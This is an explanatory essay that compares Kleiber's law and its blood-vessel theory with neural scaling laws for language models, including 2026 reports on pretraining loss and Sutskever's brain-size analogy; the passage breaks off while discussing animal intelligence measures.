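# Biological scaling laws as a precedent for neural scaling laws

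## What does Kleiber's law say, and has it been explained?

Biological scaling laws describe how the traits of living things change with size. The best known is Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use at rest rises roughly as its body mass to the power 3/4. People who study AI cite it because neural networks follow a similar mathematical pattern, in which a language model's average prediction error falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. Kleiber's law dates from 1932, and a theory published in 1997 derives it from the geometry of blood vessels, so it looks like a precedent for what such a law can mean and what might cause it. Biologists still argue about whether the law is right and whether the theory explains it, and how good the precedent is depends on both.

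### Exponents, coefficients and straight lines

Kleiber's law is a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where y is an animal's metabolic rate (the energy it uses per unit of time) and x is its body mass. If the exponent b is 3/4, an animal 100 times heavier than another uses 100^(3/4), or about 32 times, as much energy. If b is 2/3, it uses about 22 times as much. Both exponents are below 1, so metabolic rate grows sublinearly, or less than proportionally, with mass, and the larger animal uses less energy per gram. Some measures of a city's output grow superlinearly, with an exponent above 1.

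Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x. A power law therefore plots as a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying by ten, and the line's slope is the exponent b. Changing the coefficient a moves the line up or down without tilting it. Coefficients can differ a lot between groups of animals. Gavrilov, Golubeva and Bushuev (2023), in *Metabolic rate, sleep duration, and body temperature in evolution*, fitted a common exponent of 0.7248 to 1,817 species of birds and mammals. Relative to a coefficient of 1.00 for perching birds, the coefficient was 0.57 for placental mammals and 0.26 for egg-laying mammals.

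Allometry, the study of how an organism's traits change with its body size, began with a different exponent for metabolism, 2/3. If an animal doubles in length without changing shape, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so surface area scales as mass to the power 2/3. A resting animal loses heat mostly through its surface and must produce heat as fast as it loses it, so its metabolic rate should scale the same way. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) traces the idea to Sarrus and Rameaux in 1839, and its first test to Max Rubner's work on dogs in 1883.

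Max Kleiber's 1932 paper departed from this surface law, using data on 13 species of mammals with average masses from 150 grams to 679 kilograms. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz refitted his data in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001) and got an exponent of 0.738. According to *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, people first used 3/4 as an approximation to make slide-rule calculations easier, and looked for a deeper reason afterwards. *Laying down the law* (Smil, 2000) described the law as holding across 18 orders of magnitude, from microbes to whales. The law is less certain for microbes, since Dodds and colleagues cite a re-examination of the data on single-celled organisms in which the exponent runs from about 0.60 to 0.75 depending on which organisms one includes.

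### Deriving 3/4 from blood vessels

Surfaces and volumes give exponents in thirds, so a quarter is an odd thing to find in a three-dimensional animal. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed that it comes from the body's supply network. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, count eight assumptions in this WBE theory. These do most of the work:

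- The network fills space: its branches supply every part of the body.
- Capillaries, the smallest vessels, have the same size and flow in every species. Metabolic rate is then proportional to the number of capillaries.
- Natural selection has kept the energy lost in pumping blood to a minimum.
- Blood volume is proportional to body mass. (The original theory derives this from the minimum-energy assumption.)

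If the aorta splits into n smaller vessels, each of those splits into n more, and the capillaries are reached after N rounds of splitting, then there are C = n^N capillaries.

The ratio of vessel lengths between levels follows from the assumption that the network fills space, supplying the whole body. A vessel of length l serves a volume of tissue of roughly l^3. The vessels at each level together serve the whole body, and each level has n times as many vessels as the one before it. Each daughter vessel therefore serves 1/n of its parent's volume, so the ratio of daughter length to parent length is n^(-1/3).

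The radii of the blood vessels follow from minimizing the energy needed to pump blood. The heart pumps in pulses, and part of each pulse reflects back wherever a fork changes the impedance, which wastes energy. In large vessels, there is no reflection when the daughter vessels' cross-sectional areas add up to the parent's. Area is proportional to the square of the radius, so if a parent splits into n equal daughters, the ratio of daughter radius to parent radius is n^(-1/2).

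Now add up the blood. The volume at one level is the number of vessels times their cross-section times their length. One step down the tree, the number rises by a factor of n, the cross-section of each vessel falls by the same factor, and the length falls by n^(-1/3). Each level therefore holds n^(-1/3) times as much blood as the one above it, or about 79% if vessels fork in two. The sum of a long series that shrinks at this rate is a fixed multiple of its first term, which is the aorta. Measured against a capillary, the aorta is n^(N/2) = C^(1/2) times wider and n^(N/3) = C^(1/3) times longer. Its volume is larger by the width factor squared times the length factor, so:

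blood volume ∝ C × C^(1/3) = C^(4/3)

Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, and metabolic rate B is proportional to C. So M ∝ B^(4/3), and inverting this gives B ∝ M^(3/4).

Intuitively, doubling the number of capillaries takes more than double the blood, because the blood has further to travel. If blood makes up a fixed share of an animal's body, larger animals must therefore have fewer capillaries per gram.

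Only the length ratio in this argument depends on the number of dimensions. In d dimensions that ratio is n^(-1/d), so blood volume scales as C^(1 + 1/d) and the metabolic exponent is d/(d+1), which gives 2/3 for a flat animal and 3/4 for a solid one. Jayanth Banavar and colleagues reached the same formula in 1999 with a model that makes fewer assumptions and doesn't require a particular branching pattern. In their model, a body of width L has L^d evenly spread delivery sites and a blood volume that scales as L^(d+1).

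Dodds and colleagues found an apparent contradiction in that model. If delivery sites have a fixed size, their number should be proportional to body volume, and metabolic rate would then be proportional to mass. The contradiction goes away if the sites are farther apart in larger bodies. In the WBE theory, the amount of tissue that each capillary feeds has to grow as M^(1/4), so each capillary feeds ten times as much tissue in an animal 10,000 times heavier. Capillary density should therefore fall as M^(-1/4). The measurements that Dodds and colleagues cite, from various regions of muscle, give exponents from -0.21 to -0.07. The first is close to the predicted -0.25, but the last is far from it, although its error margin is wide. They also doubt that the number of capillaries limits metabolism at rest, since a resting animal does not use all of its capillaries at once.

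Their more damaging objection concerns the energy argument. They repeated the published minimisation for pulsing flow and obtained equations that contradict one another and imply vessel walls of negative thickness. After a reasonable repair, the exponent was 6/7, and for steady flow it was about 1. One can still get 3/4 by assuming that the daughter vessels' cross-sections sum to the parent's at every fork, and there is decent evidence that real vessels form a fractal tree, but then the exponent no longer follows from evolution minimising energy use. Savage and colleagues are less critical of the theory. They recover the cross-section rule for large vessels by requiring zero wave reflection at each fork, but agree that the constant number of daughters per fork is an extra assumption that cannot be derived from the minimisation.

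In 2004, Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski also criticized the model's mathematics and biology. West, Brown and Enquist replied that both were sound, and the critics responded with a second paper whose title ends "The same questions remain". Kozłowski had an alternative explanation in which the network hardly matters. Smil reported that Kozłowski and January Weiner had concluded that the pattern across species is a by-product of how selection shapes body size within each species.

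### The theory's own prediction is not quite 3/4

The sum over vessels gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. Real animals have a limited number of levels, and in the small vessels friction matters more than reflected pulses. The radius ratio that wastes the least energy there is instead n^(-1/3), which makes the total cross-section grow at each fork and the blood slow down. With that ratio every level holds the same amount of blood, so blood volume is nearly proportional to the number of capillaries, and this part of the network pulls the exponent towards 1.

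The theory puts the changeover from large to small vessels 24 levels above the capillaries, so small vessels make up 24 of a shrew's 25 levels and 24 of a human's roughly 34. Savage and colleagues modeled mammals to these specifications, spanning the eight orders of magnitude in mass from shrew to whale, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope was 0.81, which lies outside the 95% confidence interval of every exponent they knew of from measurements of resting mammals.

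The calculation also predicts that the line curves, with the slope steepest for small mammals and falling toward 3/4 for larger ones. Savage and colleagues looked for this in data from 626 species and found the opposite, a slope that tends to increase with mass. A network without a small-vessel regime would curve the right way, but blood could not unload its oxygen properly unless it slowed down before reaching the capillaries, and that slowing requires the small-vessel regime. Savage and colleagues concluded that some of the detailed assumptions need changing, but they kept the general idea that supply networks set the exponent. That position is reasonable, though it gives up the claim that the 1997 model predicts the measured exponent.

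### 2/3, 3/4 or neither

The measurements also make it hard to tell by eye whether the exponent is 3/4 or 2/3. Over the whole range from shrew to whale, the two laws' predictions diverge by less than a factor of five, while mammals of the same mass differ in metabolic rate by roughly a factor of ten.

Dodds and colleagues took 2/3 as their null hypothesis, the simplest expectation that data would have to overturn, and refitted the classic collections of mammal data with the animals split at 10 kilograms:

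| Data on mammals | Species | Exponent, all masses | Up to 10 kg | Above 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber (1932) | 13 | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.754 |
| Brody (1945) | 35 | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.760 |
| Heusner (1991) | 391 | 0.710 | 0.668 | 0.877 |

Even in Kleiber's own data, the exponent is 2/3 for animals below 10 kilograms, though this rests on only five species. In the largest collection, the data for the 357 lighter species are consistent with 2/3 and rule out 3/4, but the data for all 391 species rule out both values. For 398 bird species, the exponent was 0.664, which is also consistent with 2/3 and rules out 3/4.

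The re-examination also turned up surprises in the early evidence for the 3/4 exponent. Samuel Brody's influential list had 67 entries for mammals, but 32 of them were artificial. Most of these were calculated from earlier equations, and a few were corrected for the animals' activity. Axel Hemmingsen's 1960 work became a standard citation for the law's universality, but he had not computed a best fit to his mammal data. He drew a line with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had already established that value.

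White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, went further and argued for an exponent of 2/3. They used 619 species from 19 orders of mammals and allowed for body temperature, evolutionary kinship and digestion. Digestion may account for much of the old result. Basal metabolic rate must be measured in an animal that has finished digesting its last meal. A cow or an antelope may need a week for that, but researchers have typically fasted such animals for three days at most. Metabolism just after feeding scales with an exponent of about 0.75. Large plant-eaters make up around 5% of mammal species but 28% to 39% of the animals in the classic collections by Kleiber, Benedict and Brody, and because they are among the heaviest animals, a few of them can noticeably change the fitted exponent. Leaving out the groups that are hard to measure at rest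 gives an exponent of about 0.69, and adjusting to a common body temperature lowers it to 0.675.

West, Brown and Enquist continued to argue for 3/4 as part of a team led by Savage (2004), which assembled the 626-species compilation. A plain fit to those species gives an exponent of 0.712, between 2/3 and 3/4.

Estimates of the slope differ partly because the line on the logarithmic graph is probably curved, so a sample rich in mice gives a shallower line than one rich in cattle. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope rises with mass in both the 391-species and the 619-species collections. Later work fitted a curve by adding a squared term and a term for body temperature. Both terms were highly significant, and the curve fits mammals between 25 grams and 10 kilograms very closely. Painter attributes the curvature to the make-up of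 the body rather than the shape of the vascular tree. Brain, skin and gut lining scale differently from muscle, which stays roughly proportional to body mass, and the metabolic rate of a single cell also changes with body size.

The exponent also depends on what the animal is doing. For mammals it is about 0.69 at rest and 0.87 during the hardest exercise, but only 0.65 when cold drives metabolism to its maximum. A comparison of 127 published exponents found systematic differences between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals, and between rest, everyday activity and exercise, with no support for one universal value. White (2010), in *There is no single p*, also rejects a universal exponent. One response is the metabolic level boundaries hypothesis, which predicts an exponent anywhere between 2/3 and 1, depending on the intensity of the organism's metabolism (described in *On the thermodynamic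 origin of metabolic scaling*).

### A new case for pulse waves

Researchers are still trying to defend the 3/4 exponent. In *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, Marchesi (2026) argues that the exponent comes from the pulse and that a network built only to reduce friction could not produce it. Marchesi replaces the fixed radius ratio with a general one, n^(-1/α), where α describes how vessels narrow at a fork. The same sum over vessels then gives a metabolic exponent of dα/(2d + α). If total cross-sectional area stays the same at each fork, α is 2 and a three-dimensional animal (d = 3) gets 3/4. If vessels follow the friction-reducing rule throughout, α is 3 and metabolic rate becomes almost proportional to mass.

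The general formula is useful, but Marchesi is wrong to present the paper as overturning the WBE theory. Marchesi says that the theory assumes α = 3 everywhere and therefore contradicts itself. But according to both Savage and colleagues and Dodds and colleagues, the theory uses α = 2 in the large vessels and derives that value from pulse reflections, so it included the physics of the pulse from the start. Marchesi's value of 2 also requires that a pulse travel at the same speed in wide and narrow vessels. If it travels faster in narrow ones, as in one standard model of elastic arteries that the paper considers, matching gives α = 5/2 and a metabolic exponent of about 0.88.

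The paper does make testable predictions. Below a body mass of roughly 9 grams (anywhere from 3 to 21 grams, depending on the threshold chosen), friction should dominate even in the aorta, and the slope should steepen towards 0.88 or more. Marchesi cites reports of exponents between 0.87 and 0.95 in small mammals as support. This prediction fits poorly with the bend in the larger collections, where the slope is shallower among small mammals, but the very smallest species are too few and too scattered to settle the question. For the 17 species under 10 grams in the 391-species collection, the slope's confidence interval runs from below zero to 1.7. Other predictions look easier to test clearly. A chick embryo at the stage when its beating heart serves a nearly flat sheet of vessels should show an exponent close to 2/3, which should then move towards 3/4 as the network gains depth. The bundle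 of fibres that carries the heartbeat's electrical signal should have a cross-section that grows as M^(3/4). Anyone with archived heart tissue from enough species could measure this.

### Fit and cause

*An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* describes the link between metabolism and size as well characterised "but arguably, never explained". Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, argues that long disputes over laws like Kleiber's come mainly from conflicting methods and interpretations, and much less from new findings. That fits much of the debate over Kleiber's law, although knowing which animals had finished digesting their food clearly helped.

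A straight line can fit the data closely across eight orders of magnitude, and be good enough for rough estimates, while its exponent and cause remain open. For Kleiber's 13 species, a line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of metabolic rate. But Savage and colleagues also got more than 99% for artificial animals whose networks, by construction, do not follow a power law.

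## Do neural scaling laws have the same kind of cause?

Neural scaling laws are power laws fitted to the loss of language models. Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text outside its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these errors over many tokens (words and word fragments). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

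No model can reach zero loss, because many words could sensibly follow "I really like". The part of the loss that scaling can't remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is reducible. The exponent depends heavily on how one treats the irreducible loss.

### From a million times the compute to 64 times

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws with no floor on the loss. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 0.095 for training data and 0.050 for compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). The exponents are negative because loss falls, but researchers usually omit the minus sign. All three are much smaller than Kleiber's 3/4. At a compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

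Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant for the irreducible loss. Their fit, which people call the Chinchilla law after one of their models, has the form:

loss = L₀ + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, L₀ is the irreducible loss, and A and B are coefficients. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data behind this fit and got a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28.

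Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against data. At the best split, the compute exponent is the product of the parameter and data exponents divided by their sum. The original Chinchilla exponents give about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the refitted exponents, it takes about 50 times. If both exponents are exactly 1/3, the compute exponent is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute.

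The factor of a million is for halving the total loss, and the factor of 64 is for halving only its reducible part. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the exponent of the reducible part multiplied by that part's share of the total. If the reducible part makes up 30% of the loss and falls with an exponent of 1/6, the total has a slope of 0.05, which is what Kaplan and colleagues found. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the irreducible part may not explain the whole difference between their exponents. The slope flattens as the reducible share shrinks, so the total loss follows a curve on these axes. Kleiber's line probably bends too, and in both cases the exponent from a straight-line fit depends on the range of sizes in the sample.

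### Dimensions, neurons and word statistics

Of the neural theories, Sharma and Kaplan's in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022) looks the most like West, Brown and Enquist's. They assume that the data vary along only d independent directions. A network with N parameters can divide this space into about N regions and fit a linear function in each. The width of a region shrinks as N^(-1/d). The error of a linear fit grows as the square of that width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so loss falls as N^(-4/d).

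The WBE exponent, d/(d+1), also depends on a dimension, and both derivations use the fact that dividing a d-dimensional volume into N equal pieces makes each piece N^(-1/d) times as wide as the whole. After that step, the derivations have nothing in common. The WBE theory adds up the blood in a tree of vessels, and its d is 3 because bodies are three-dimensional. Nobody knows the d of language in advance. Inferring it from the fitted exponents gives about 53 for the 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 and about 12 for the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, a more than fourfold difference.

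In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat neurons as a resource that a network divides among subtasks, and they compare a model to a species that evolves to build organs from limited nutrients. In their simplest experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to compute x² under a penalty that discouraged it from using many neurons. When they relaxed the penalty, the network used more neurons, and its error fell in inverse proportion to the number used. When a network learned two such tasks at once, the ratio of neurons between the tasks stayed constant as the total grew.

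If language consists of many subtasks that behave this way, loss is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Song and colleagues argue, on some further assumptions, that the number of parameters grows as the cube of the number of neurons. That gives a parameter exponent of 1/3, very close to Chinchilla's 0.34. The match depends heavily on the cube. In a network that gets wider without getting deeper, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, and the same argument would give 1/2. The organ analogy also fails in the cases that make allometry most interesting. Subtasks with constant shares of the neurons correspond to organs with constant shares of the body, but brain, skin and gut lining do not grow in proportion to muscle as animals get larger.

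Other theories trace the exponent to the training text. Some features of language are common and most are rare, and their frequencies follow a power law. If a model learns the common features first, its loss should also fall as a power law, with an exponent that depends on the one in the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. This approach has the advantage that researchers can measure the text before they train the model.

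But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power laws in the loss even when the training data contained none. A power law in the loss is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a power law in the data, though word statistics may still matter in real language models.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from how today's language models work, and hardly depend on the text. They divide the reducible loss into three parts:

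- Training time, with an exponent of 1/3. The cause is softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. As predictions get sharper, the signal that drives learning fades.
- Width, with an exponent of 1. Width is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of a token. Models pack in more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features interfere. The average squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m.
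- Depth, with an exponent of 1. Most layers make similar small corrections, and averaging independent errors over more layers reduces their mean square in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

A simplified case shows where the exponent of 1/3 can come from. Suppose training mainly multiplies the scores by a growing factor s, and the loss falls as 1/s. The slope of the loss, which sets how fast s grows, is then proportional to 1/s². So s grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as one over that cube root.

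The other exponents follow from these. The parameter count is about 12 × width² × depth, and width is proportional to depth at the best shape, so both grow as the cube root of the parameter count. The parameter exponent is therefore 1/3. When a model trains on its data only once, the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, so the data exponent is also 1/3. The compute exponent is then 1/6.

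Song and colleagues reached the same exponent of 1/3 for parameters in a different way. Superposition did not appear in their experiments, and they found that averaging did not explain the fall in error for x². We therefore can't tell which mechanism is at work from an exponent of about 1/3, much as we can't use 3/4 to distinguish the WBE theory from the simpler network model of Banavar and colleagues.

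Liu and Gore call their proposal a universality class, a physics term for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. If they are right, better data or a better architecture would improve only the coefficients. The WBE theory also has a single exponent for birds and mammals and a coefficient that varies from group to group.

Liu and Gore test the idea on three families of models. For Pythia, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients. The curves match the losses well. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, which is decent support. The Pythia evidence for width and depth is much weaker, since they fitted a formula with three adjustable numbers to only six models. The Chinchilla data cover a wider range of shapes and also agree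 with the formula, once undertrained models are left out. In Farseer, width is always proportional to depth, so the data can't separate their effects. The Farseer data do agree with exponents of 1/3 for parameters and data, and in both Chinchilla and Farseer, the loss at the best use of compute is consistent with an exponent of 1/6.

A good fit with exponents chosen in advance is weak evidence for those exponents. Hemmingsen's line for mammals also seemed to fit well in 1960, and he had taken its slope from Kleiber and Brody. Liu and Gore report that freely fitted exponents also worked well in their earlier papers, but a stronger test would compare 1/3 with specific alternatives on the same data.

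The main rival is the view that the data determine the exponents. Liu and Gore put the exponent predicted from language statistics at 0.14 to 0.19 and accept that this matches early training, but the curve later steepens to about 1/3. They propose that the data set the exponent while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that softmax sets it once they sharpen. This may well be right, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because one can attribute an exponent that doesn't fit to the early regime unless the boundary is clear beforehand. Other predictions of the theory are less flexible, such as that the exponents should stay the same in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

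### Energy used and error left

Kleiber's law describes how much energy an animal uses, while a neural scaling law describes the error that remains after a network is trained. The closest match to metabolic rate in a neural network would be the computation it does per token. In a standard network, this is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the exponent is about 1, and the cause is well understood. Biologists also don't have to subtract an unknown floor from metabolic rate before they fit a line.

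The proposed causes also differ. The neural theories derive their exponents from the structure of the data or from the mathematics of training. None of them involves a supply network or requires natural selection to have minimised anything. Like the WBE theory, they propose that something general fixes the exponent while details affect the coefficient, but that idea is useful mainly for suggesting what to measure.

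AI researchers can measure scaling exponents under much more controlled conditions than biologists can. They can train the same architecture on the same text at twenty sizes, then change one ingredient and repeat the experiment. Biologists comparing a shrew with a cow have to account for ancestry, body temperature and whether the cow is still digesting food. Neural exponents should therefore be easier to determine, and at small scale they probably are. At the largest scale, each training run is very expensive, and companies rarely publish their models' losses.

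### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In a rare disclosure in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss under its other name, log-perplexity, and proposes it as a common measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and uses a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a newer model. This means the average probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

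Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Their horizontal axis is the release date, so the sevenfold speed-up is a change in loss per year and doesn't by itself show that the scaling exponent has changed. Testing that would require the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka wished for. The speed-up still needs an explanation, because if the law stays fixed and compute multiplies by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year. A steeper exponent could explain the speed-up, but so could a better coefficient or a burst of spending.

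The extra compute needed to reduce the loss depends on the floor, and KIberblick notes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the compute exponent is 1/6, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times the compute with a floor of zero, 15 times with a floor of 0.5, and 53 times with a floor of 0.6.

The history of OpenAI's models suggests that spending and coefficients explain much of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then dropped a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards. *gw's Shortform* (2026), in a forum reply to METR, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on compute it had not been using. gw admits that this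 is a guess from public remarks, but it fits the timing and doesn't require a new exponent.

Better methods can change the coefficient substantially. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They compared the models on benchmark questions because loss on a fixed text is a poor measure when the training data vary. The same problem affects OpenAI's record. Its test text is code, so adding code to the training data could lower the loss without any general gain in efficiency.

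Exponents and coefficients are also harder to separate than they look in the formula. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations whose benefit grows with scale. In an invented example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Such an improvement would make the line steeper as well as lower, raising a compute exponent of 1/6 to about 0.19 over that range. Under Liu and Gore's theory, mixture of experts should not change the exponent, so measuring its real effect would be a good test of the theory.

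Part of the acceleration might not be real. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens are longer, the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later jump. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

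Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, also plotted against time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a company's total spending on training would be the wrong horizontal axis too. Identifying the cause would require losses from models of several sizes trained with a 2025 recipe and several trained with a 2026 recipe, plotted against pretraining compute. If all the points fell on one curve, the cause would be spending. With the floor subtracted, two parallel lines would mean a better coefficient, and two lines with different slopes would mean a new exponent.

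## What do brain size and energy cost show about returns to scale in intelligence?

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued that pretraining would end because computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not. He then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lay along one straight line, and humans and their extinct relatives lay along a steeper one. In the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, Sutskever calls this a precedent, an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, took him to mean that AI might also find a way to scale beyond pretraining.

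### Brains against bodies

A neural scaling law relates performance to resources. Sutskever's graph instead relates brain mass, which is a resource, to body mass, so it doesn't show returns to scale in intelligence. Similarly, if a company started putting a larger share of its revenue into training compute, a graph of its compute spending against its revenue would get steeper, even if each unit of compute improved performance by the same amount as before.

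A slope of this kind can also be steep simply because body mass grew little. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives skull capacity as about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* and 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, roughly a tripling. If body mass doubled over the same period, the slope would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If body mass grew by only half, the slope would be 2.7 for the same increase in skull capacity.

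The line for other mammals also curves. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species and found that the curve flattens as bodies get bigger. One curve for all mammals fitted far better than a separate straight line for each order, such as rodents or carnivores. An order of large animals has a shallow slope because it sits on the flatter part of the curve, whereas biologists had attributed the orders' different slopes to different rules of brain evolution. A different slope in one group is therefore weak evidence of a new rule. Hominids are still an exception, because relative brain mass on the branch leading to humans evolved 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate.

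Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at that exception in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. Using 285 hominin skulls, they separated changes within each species from differences between species. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and this increase was faster in more recent species. Within a species, brain size had no significant relationship with body mass, so a line relating the two describes the increase poorly.

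Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Similarly, Sutskever suggested in a 2017 talk that once an early human's main threat was other humans, every gain in intelligence raised the standard that rivals had to meet. The AI counterpart is self-play, in which systems train by competing with each other. This idea is much easier to test than the slide, since researchers can measure how much, if at all, self-play improves a language model. The fossil evidence is disputed. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a fourfold increase in brain size over seven million years, but with long periods of no growth, and argues that gradual social processes within species would have left a smoother record.

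The slide gives no exponent for the new kind of scaling and no conditions under which to expect it. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described a move from an age of scaling to an age of research, which is no more specific. His claim that pretraining would end is easier to check, although he set no date. It hasn't come true so far, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026.

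### Neurons per gram

Brain mass is only a rough guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving preserved brain tissue in detergent, which leaves a suspension of cell nuclei, and then staining a sample to see what share of the nuclei belong to neurons. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so the number of neurons per gram falls as brain mass to the power -0.37. In primates, this number falls much more slowly, with an exponent of -0.12. Both figures are from *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011).

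Multiplying neuron density by brain mass gives the number of neurons, which rises as brain mass to the power 0.63 in rodents and 0.88 in primates. A brain ten times heavier has about 4 times as many neurons in rodents and 7.5 times as many in primates. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has about 1.5 billion neurons, the same as an owl monkey.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons in 1.5 kilograms. That is roughly ten times as many as Herculano-Houzel would expect in a rodent brain of that mass, but it is normal for a primate brain of that size. Humans have a scaled-up primate brain. If there is a different kind of scaling, it began with the primates, tens of millions of years before the first hominids, so Sutskever's graph shows the break in the wrong place.

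Elephants offer a test of whether intelligence depends on the number of neurons, because their brains are heavier than ours. Herculano-Houzel's group counted the neurons in an elephant's brain and found more than in a human's. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and the cortex had fewer than ours. One possible conclusion is that only cortical neurons matter for intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* uses that measure, and points to crows and parrots as very smart birds with tiny brains full of tiny neurons. This may well be right, but switching from whole-brain to cortical neurons after seeing the count makes the elephant a weaker test.

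### Which animals do well on tests?

Showing that more neurons make an animal smarter also requires a measure of intelligence. For decades, researchers assumed that they should first correct brain size for body size. The simplest correction, dividing brain mass by body mass, fails because it ranks marmosets above humans. BrainFacts' *Does Brain Size Matter?* puts the marmoset's brain at 2.7% of its body mass and the human's at 2.0%. The encephalization quotient is a more careful correction that divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans score about seven relative to other mammals. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the quotient also ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas have greater cognitive ability.

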